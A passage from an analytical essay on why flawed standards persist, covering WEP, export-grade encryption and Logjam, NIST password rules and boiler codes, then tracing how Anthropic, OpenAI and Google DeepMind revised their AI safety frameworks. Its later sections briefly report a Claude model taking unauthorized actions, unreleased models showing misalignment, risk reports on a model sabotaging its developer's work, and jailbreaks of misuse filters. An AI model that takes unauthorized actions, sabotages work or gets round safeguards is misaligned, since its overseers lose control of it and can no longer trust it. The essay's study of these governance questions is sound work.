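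Logjam followed two months later and exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that a server signed its half of the key exchange without indicating which mode it was using. An attacker could therefore request the weak mode and pass the server's answer to the browser as if it belonged to the strong one.

The attack took little computation to repeat because most of the work of breaking the encryption depends only on the prime number used in the exchange, and many servers used the same one. For a 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a week of preparation, after which they could break each connection in about a minute. Among the vulnerable popular sites, 82 percent used a single prime. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server, had built it into their software in 2005, five years after the government relaxed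 the export rules.

Internet-wide scans found that the weak modes were still common. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when FREAK became public. Later scans found that this share had fallen to 6.5 percent, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent over the same period. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the most popular sites were vulnerable to Logjam.

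Publicity helped most when the repair was simple. Administrators could change a setting to turn off the mode that Logjam exploited, and by August 2016 only about 1 percent of servers still supported it. A third attack, DROWN, affected 33 percent of servers when researchers announced it in March 2016 and still affected 16 percent that August. It depended on SSLv2, a protocol designed, deployed and deprecated in 1995. David Adrian told Threatpost that removing SSLv2 was harder because the old software could be on another server or even in another country.

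Adrian doubted that anyone had used the attacks, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. The episode is therefore better evidence of a lasting vulnerability than of lasting harm. But it shows that what engineers build to comply with a law can remain after the law is repealed.

Logjam also shows a risk of standardization. Security experts had encouraged websites to use Diffie-Hellman, the type of key exchange that Logjam attacked, because it should protect past messages even if someone later steals a server's key. Adrian and colleagues concluded that this advice may have made many servers less secure. They estimated that a government had the resources to break a 1,024-bit prime that many servers shared, and that breaking just one would expose connections to about 18 percent of popular secure sites. AI developers that all rely on the same test for dangerous capabilities could similarly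 all miss whatever that test fails to detect.

### Password advice that NIST reversed

In 2004 the US standards agency NIST published guidance that encouraged organizations to require passwords to mix letters, digits and symbols, and to have people change them regularly. Bill Burr, who drafted the password advice in 2003, later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had wanted to study real passwords but could not get them. He relied partly on a 1980s paper and came to regret much of what he wrote.

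Researchers got better evidence as they obtained real passwords. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old passwords from thousands of university accounts. For about 17 percent of the accounts, someone who knew the previous password could guess the next one in fewer than five tries. Many people had met the requirement to change their passwords by changing only a digit or a symbol.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017, 13 years after publishing it and seven years after that study. According to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-63B Rev4*, the 2017 version said that organizations "should not" require particular mixtures of characters, and the 2025 version says they "shall not." NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) uses "should not" to discourage a practice and "shall not" to prohibit it for anyone who claims to conform. The 2025 version also prohibits routine password changes,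 but organizations must still require a new password if there is evidence that the old one has been compromised.

NIST had the authority to revise this guidance, but by its own account the 2025 revision took almost four years, two public drafts and responses to nearly 6,000 comments. The consultation probably improved the result, but the same schedule would be slow for a rule about AI models that developers replace every few months.

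Revising the guidance also did not bring most websites into line with it. For *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, Alroomi and Li automatically created test accounts to find out which passwords sites would accept. Of the 20,119 sites where they completed the test in December 2021, about 42 percent met NIST's 2004 guidelines and 31 percent met the 2017 ones.

The 42 percent may include sites that met the lowest 2004 level without deliberately following the old advice, and some sites may meet both versions. Clearer evidence of the old advice's influence is that 18 percent of sites still required at least one digit more than four years after NIST had advised against such rules. The figure was 29 percent among sites ranked in the top 10,000. But many sites were simply careless. About 12 percent accepted a single-character password, which no NIST guideline ever recommended.

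*Evaluating Password Composition Policy and Password Meters of Popular Websites* (2023) tested 100 popular sites against NIST's criteria and found that, on average, 53.5 percent did not comply.

Much of the delay may come from default settings that nobody thinks about. Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985* reports that Alroomi and Li found insecure policies closely matching the defaults in popular web software such as WooCommerce and Shopify. The companies behind this software could improve many sites at once by changing a default, whereas NIST has to persuade each organization separately.

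Other rulebooks also kept the old advice in use. The payment card industry's security standard still required password changes every 90 days after NIST had advised against them. The same industry had used its contracts to force shops to stop using WEP, so its enforcement power helped remove one error and preserve another.

### The early internet is a weaker example

The California report uses the internet's early security choices to argue for acting early on AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that described 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganized to secure easily. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The report concludes that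 by 2002 the internet's security flaws had "effectively become locked in."

This error is harder to date precisely than WEP because it was a collection of design choices that no single body could withdraw. The Morris worm is also poor evidence that the network's basic design was at fault. It spread mainly through bugs in particular programs and through weak passwords, which administrators could fix without rebuilding the internet.

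The report estimates that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year, but it does not say how much of that loss a more secure early design would have prevented. Engineers reduced the damage by adding encryption on top of the original network, which was cheaper than replacing it but created new problems, including the export-grade modes.

The example supports a narrower claim, that security is often easier to include before millions of people depend on a system. It gives less reason to think that officials in the 1970s could have written the right rules, and the Internet Governance Project objected on those grounds.

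### A boiler code that kept improving

Steam boilers are a more encouraging case. By one commonly quoted count, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and in 1907 the state passed a boiler safety law. Other states began to write different rules, which meant manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for each market.

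The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code. It completed the first edition in 1914 and published it in 1915. ASME has revised the code ever since and now publishes a new edition every two years. Between editions, its committees of manufacturers, users, insurers and inspectors answer questions about what the rules mean.

In the first decade of the 20th century, boiler explosions killed a few hundred Americans in a typical year. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels from 1992 to 2001, or about 13 a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the decline is too large for differences in counting to explain.

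The code was not the only cause of the improvement. Electric motors replaced many factory steam engines, materials improved, and state inspectors enforced the rules. The code was also easier to revise because each new edition generally applies to new boilers, so manufacturers can adopt a better design without owners scrapping their old equipment. But boilers built to earlier editions stay in service for decades and need regular inspection.

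Supporters of early adoption can point to the boiler code as a rough first version that people improved through use. But boilers had been exploding for most of a century before the code was written, so it was not an early response to the danger. Critics such as Siméon Campos could answer that engineers learned from a great many deaths, as they did in aviation.

An earlier steamboat law bears more directly on the fear that weak rules keep out strong ones. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838, but steamboat boilers continued to explode. In 1852 it passed a much stricter law with a system of federal inspection. The weak law did not prevent the strong one, but 14 years passed between them.

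### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known story about lock-in may be wrong. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior keyboard layout from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

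In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy's comparison was poorly controlled and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, had apparently been involved in it. They gave more weight to a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration. In that study, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When QWERTY typists then received similar extra training, they improved faster than the Dvorak group.

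This does not prove that QWERTY is the best layout. The 1956 study had only ten typists in each group, and some other research found an advantage of a few percent for Dvorak's layout. But an advantage that small might not repay the cost of retraining. If it didn't, keeping QWERTY would not be an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

The dispute shows why it is important to check whether a better alternative existed and was worth switching to. WEP and export-grade encryption clearly meet this test, because better methods were available and researchers had demonstrated attacks on the old ones. The old password rules probably meet it too, though it is hard to say how many break-ins they caused. The early internet is a doubtful case, because nobody built a more secure network to compare it with.

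### Standards that people revised without much notice

WEP and the export rules are well known because they went wrong, so they are a biased sample. A standard that a committee quietly corrected is unlikely to become a case study.

The Wi-Fi standard provides some evidence of this bias. Carpenter counted the features that its maintainers had labeled obsolete. The 2012 edition had 14, and the maintainers removed all of them in the 2016 edition, including two entire transmission methods, one of which used infrared light. The 2016 edition had 29, and the maintainers removed 25 of them in the draft of the next edition. They therefore removed 39 of 43 features by the following edition, so WEP's long survival was unusual.

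Those 43 entries are not a fair sample of flawed standards either. Engineers may have labeled a feature obsolete only when almost nobody used it, which would have made it easy to remove. Success stories can also be selective. ASME, for example, has good reason to celebrate its own boiler code.

A better study would follow every standard that an organization adopted in a given year, recording which ones had serious flaws, when someone noticed and how long people kept using them after that. It would still miss flaws that nobody had found, such as the one behind Logjam before 2015. The cases here suggest what makes an error last, but we can't use them to estimate how often errors do.

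### Why some errors last longer

The delays look different depending on whether we measure changes to the rule or changes in what people did.

| Standard | Adopted | Flaw known | Official change | Evidence of later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEP | 1997 | 2000–2001 | Replacements in 2003–2004, card industry deadline in 2010 | 0.16% of networks in a Dublin suburb in 2022 |
| Export-grade encryption | 1990s | Weak from the start, new attacks in 2015 | US rules relaxed in 2000 | 36.7% of trusted web servers in March 2015 |
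| NIST password advice | 2004 | By 2010 | Reversed in 2017, stricter in 2025 | 18% of tested sites required a digit in 2021 |

Revising a rule therefore has at least two costs, which often fall on different people. A committee pays to rewrite the rule, and users pay to replace equipment, find old software or retrain staff. The users' costs were usually larger in these cases, and the people who wrote the rule had little control over them.

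**Installed equipment** slows change when a correction requires replacing hardware or finding forgotten software. AI safety frameworks have an advantage because developers replace their main models within months and can update the filters on models they run themselves. That advantage is lost with models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot add a safeguard to copies already on other people's computers.

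Compatibility is a reason to keep an old option for the few who still need it. A website that drops an old encryption mode, for example, may lose some visitors. This pressure is weaker for AI safety frameworks, because a company can abandon a poor test without preventing anyone from using its model. The pressure could increase if regulators and outside evaluators began to rely on one format or set of tests to compare companies.

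Legal force can preserve an error or help to remove it. Export rules led engineers to add weak encryption modes, which remained after the rules changed. The card industry's contracts gave shops a deadline to stop using WEP, a flawed Wi-Fi security standard, but also kept routine password changes in use. Mandatory AI rules would similarly make companies adopt whatever the rules contained, so it would matter more that someone could correct them quickly.

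The lack of an owner may be the feature of these cases that matters most for AI. ASME maintains the boiler code and NIST maintains its password guidance, but after 2000 nobody was responsible for removing export-grade encryption from the world's servers. Similarly, nobody can revise all the policies and laws that borrowed from Anthropic's original framework, so an error could survive in them even after Anthropic corrected its own framework.

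People tend to forget exceptions. The export-grade modes stayed in servers partly because most users never saw them. The contractor gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was a similar exception. A company could reduce the risk of forgetting exceptions by keeping a list of them and giving each one an end date.

Errors in AI frameworks may also be harder to find than errors in encryption. Anyone could read the WEP standard and test it with a laptop, and researchers could scan the whole internet to count vulnerable servers. AI companies keep some details of their bioweapon tests secret because the questions and answers could help an attacker. As a result, fewer people can check the tests, and a company might keep using a bad one because nobody outside has been able to show its flaws.

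## How AI companies have revised their own safety policies

A company can revise its policy faster than a committee can revise a standard, so company policies are a good place to look for learning from use. Karnofsky's case for early adoption suggests that companies that are learning should be able to name what they learned before each change, and should sometimes tighten a rule to their own disadvantage.

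Anthropic offers the most evidence, because it has revised its policy often and kept a public record. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes in all nine versions, usually with reasons. The log is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of what changed than of why.

### The first year

In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

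Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and also whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without first amending the policy. Some testers had skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one domain around the sixfold margin, and it said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

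Anthropic judged that the four lapses posed minimal risk. They are still evidence for adopting rules early, because three of them came from requirements that turned out to be ambiguous or to demand more than the science could yet support. These faults would have been hard to find by debating a draft.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, addressed most of the problems with the earlier version. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months because the old schedule had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, it required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Because of this requirement, Claude Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards in 2025 even though nobody had shown that it needed them.

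Anthropic also changed which abilities trigger stronger safeguards. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered ASL-3. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify such strong safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

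There are specific reasons for these changes, as Karnofsky's test requires, but they also made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could report being three days late only because it had promised to test every three months. If a company promises only a convincing argument, outsiders have to judge whether the argument is good, and they may not have the evidence they need.

### Two amendments in the spring of 2025

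Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. Anthropic also split its AI-research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

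Version 2.2 changed little more than a footnote, but it came out on May 14, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new footnote extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards. A successful jailbreak could give many people access to dangerous help, so the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

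Both explanations may be true. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it was about to apply, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have reached the same view of the threat without a release approaching.

### What the safeguards taught Anthropic

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is the bioweapon filters. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about false alarms, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very similar to its policy. He is much less sure that the filters were worth the effort.

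In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on the safeguards it used to meet the ASL-3 standard. Afterward, when staff proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report. This discouraged careless changes but still allowed sensible ones. The report also became the model for Anthropic's later risk reports.

The policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, but Karnofsky worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer overall. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure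 is consistent with Karnofsky's worry, although it does not show how serious the issues were.

The thresholds worked less well than the safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed one, and that this would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But its biology results remained ambiguous, even after the laboratory trial. Anthropic concluded that it had a weak case for asking others to act while it was uncertain itself.

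Models' ability to do AI research was becoming just as hard to judge. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

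### Pressure to stay below the line

The most troubling lesson was about the next levels of requirements for future models, which people at Anthropic generally took to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The top level of the security scale developed by RAND, a research institute, is meant to stop the most capable of those attackers, and RAND describes that level as "currently not possible."

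Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet such requirements in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The teams no longer had the urgency that had helped with ASL-3. They could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not take effect soon.

The people assessing the models also knew that the policy would require a costly pause if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted it removed.

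A severe consequence gives a company a strong reason to prepare, but also a reason to doubt any test that would trigger it. Arguments for early adoption usually leave out this weakness in if-then commitments. In the two-period example, the weakness lowers the chance that using a framework will reveal a flaw.

Anthropic chose to weaken the consequence of crossing a threshold. It could instead have reduced the pressure by letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed one. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental. He adds that independent reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them.

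### A voluntary policy that took a year to change

Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026. He had always thought of the first policy as a rough version that the company would improve, but he found that people treated it as a "sacred cow" and many saw any loosening as dishonorable, whatever the reasons. He says he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected this.

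By his account, Anthropic spent a year under a rule that some of its staff thought was doing harm. The formal procedure did not cause the delay, since the board approved versions 2.1 and 2.2 without much trouble that same year. Some parts of the policy were harder to change than others. Rewording a threshold was easy, but removing a promise to stop was hard because the company's reputation depended on it.

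A year is short compared with the 13 years NIST took to reverse its password advice, but a frontier AI company may release several models in a year.

It is less clear that this was harmful lock-in. A promise that a company can drop without embarrassment would not force it to do anything, so some of the friction helped make the policy useful. Karnofsky accepts that there should be some friction, though less than he met. He is also describing a rewrite that he led, and the critics deny that the old rule was worse.

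### Dropping the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise that the company will not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0.

Anthropic had been widening its escape clause for some time, as Williams and Freund document for the research organization GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

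Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic was supposed to have strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now promises a more modest set regardless of what rivals do, including at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, such as security against state-level theft, have become recommendations for the whole industry.

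Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close but cannot make that argument.

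The company added two kinds of document to compensate. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. It keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, and grades its own progress. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not stop it from training a model.

Some smaller deletions may also have mattered. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, and also cyberattacks, which it had previously listed as a danger under assessment. About two months later, it announced Mythos, whose cyber capabilities alarmed governments. Anthropic also removed the lower AI-research threshold, two weeks after admitting it could barely rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a full written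 case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the highest requirements. Karnofsky puts most weight on the design flaws. He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would fail, because some rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and the public, having seen no convincing evidence of danger, would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

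Critics, including Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Mowshowitz added that the new policy is designed around flexibility, so its text reveals less about what Anthropic will do. Oliver Habryka agreed that the old policy had always allowed revision, but said others had often dismissed or insulted people who predicted that Anthropic would revise it. Karnofsky conceded that the old policy seemed like a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

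The critics are right that Anthropic benefited from an impression it did not correct, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have kept the rule. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They reason that Anthropic could have followed the rule and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

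Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither measure depends on what rivals do, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out. They also object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

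### Four more amendments in under five months

Anthropic then revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly to clarify it. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

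The threshold for automated AI research caused the most trouble. In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since progress also depends on computing power. Version 3.1 specified that the rate of progress must double. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring two successive ninefold gains, or an 81-fold improvement.

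By July people had found another gap in the threshold. If AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools kept it steady, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this case, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and here the slowdown and the help from AI tools might continue to cancel out. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize."

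This was at least the fifth wording of an AI-research threshold in 21 months. Supporters of early adoption can reasonably call the revisions a success, since people found each problem when they tried to apply the rule, and Anthropic fixed it within months. But the July wording also made the threshold harder to cross.

Version 3.4 also changed who could read the unredacted risk reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. In return, it must disclose in the public version that it has redacted something.

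Within about six weeks of setting the first goals in its Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had launched several ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. These were easy goals, since launching a project is much simpler than succeeding at it. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic also set a harder goal, which was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal by January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6. This is a good result for a nonbinding target, although Anthropic wrote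 the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome.

### Meeting the AI-research threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. On November 10, less than nine months later, the company told investors that it had met one of them, the AI-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company had earlier warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

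The finding was unusual because it did not concern any existing model. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

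Williams and Freund point out that the threshold in version 3.0 was close to the old policy's higher AI-research threshold. If Anthropic had concluded under version 2.2 that a model had crossed that threshold, it would probably have had to stop or use the escape clause. Under version 3.4, the same finding does not require a pause, but the company has to pursue its planned safeguards and report on them. It must also obtain a full outside review, but only once a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic does not believe Mythos 5.2 has, so this duty may not have started.

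Karnofsky had predicted that risk assessments would become more honest once a bad result no longer forced the company to stop. The November finding is some evidence for this, since Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold before it had a model that clearly did. But Anthropic may have had other reasons for declaring this. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, and five days earlier METR, an outside evaluator, had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

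Critics can draw the opposite lesson. Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, but the policy did not make the company stop anything.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which news reports described differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay in release.

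Amodei's words show that these were separate decisions. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters against misuse. Amodei gave no end date. The pause did not withdraw models that were already public, and because it covered only general release, selected customers may still have been able to use new ones. Amodei also said that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

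*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks for its next model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

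The policy did not require any of this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral." The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also has to delay if all its competitors have shown that their most capable models are safe and it has not, but nobody has claimed that all its competitors have shown this. The closest thing to a requirement is the promise to keep the weapons filters at least as robust as the original ones. Amodei was applying a higher standard because he thought more capable models needed it.

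After two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and said it did not plan to release a model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

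Anthropic delayed training at least twice in the nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. These delays suggest that a company may slow down even without such a promise. They also complicate Karnofsky's argument, because he had expected that slowing down alone would make Anthropic look alarmist. But he was worried about a pause that might last years, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice.

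Outsiders can't easily verify how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Gangwar reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees to safety and security work, which suggests that it did give something up, but this doesn't show whether its training schedule changed.

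Competition still limited what Anthropic would do alone. In the same announcement, it introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants legislation to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how far Anthropic thinks it can go on safety without a law.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and labeled it a beta. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

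OpenAI simplified its framework in April 2025, keeping only the high and critical levels. A model at the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development. The revised framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the issue through its rules for users and for model behavior.

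Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and described it as exploratory. The framework set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, but did not say which safeguards each required. In February 2025 the company recommended a security level for each threshold, added a process for approving releases, and began to address models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

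All three companies found that their first versions gave some dangers too much or too little weight, and all three reduced the role of self-replication. They disagreed about influence over people's beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. If both decisions came from experience, that experience did not clearly show whether a framework should cover this kind of influence.

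OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are hard to compare. OpenAI's highest level, "critical", includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold while far from OpenAI's critical level.

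The companies' revisions were most alike in how they dealt with rivals. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

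So within about six months, three leading developers had each made their promises depend partly on what the others did. None of them cited a test result or a failed safeguard that made this necessary. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat, but in this respect Anthropic was following Google DeepMind. Its 2026 rewrite, with its separate recommendations for the industry, moved it closer to a position that Google DeepMind had held for a year.

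OpenAI may soon revise its framework again. In August 2026 it paused some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting a safety document that dated mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. This was apparently the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI had overhauled that policy in 2025, so the description fits it only loosely.

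### Experience, competition or both

The table sorts the main changes by their most likely cause. These judgments are rough because companies rarely admit to weakening a safeguard for commercial reasons.

| Change | Effect | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often and drops the sixfold margin, 2024 | Looser | Experience |
| Anthropic must show that a model is below a threshold, 2024 | Stricter | Experience |
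| All three companies reduce the role of self-replication, 2024–2025 | Looser | Experience, perhaps with some imitation |
| All three companies tie promises to rivals' conduct, 2024–2025 | Looser | Competition |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, 2025 | Looser | Both |
| OpenAI removes persuasion, 2025 | Looser | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, 2025 | Stricter | New research more than use |
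| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Looser | Both |
| Anthropic adds risk reports and a Roadmap, 2026 | Stricter | Experience |
| Anthropic rewords its AI-research threshold, 2026 | Clearer, but harder to cross | Experience |

The pause commitment is the hardest case. Experience showed that the thresholds were ambiguous and that a severe penalty distorted the assessments. These are good reasons to change how Anthropic decides that a model is dangerous, but weaker reasons to remove the duty to stop once it has decided. Anthropic removed that duty mainly because it expected rivals to continue, which it could have predicted in 2023 and partly did, since it included an escape clause from the start.

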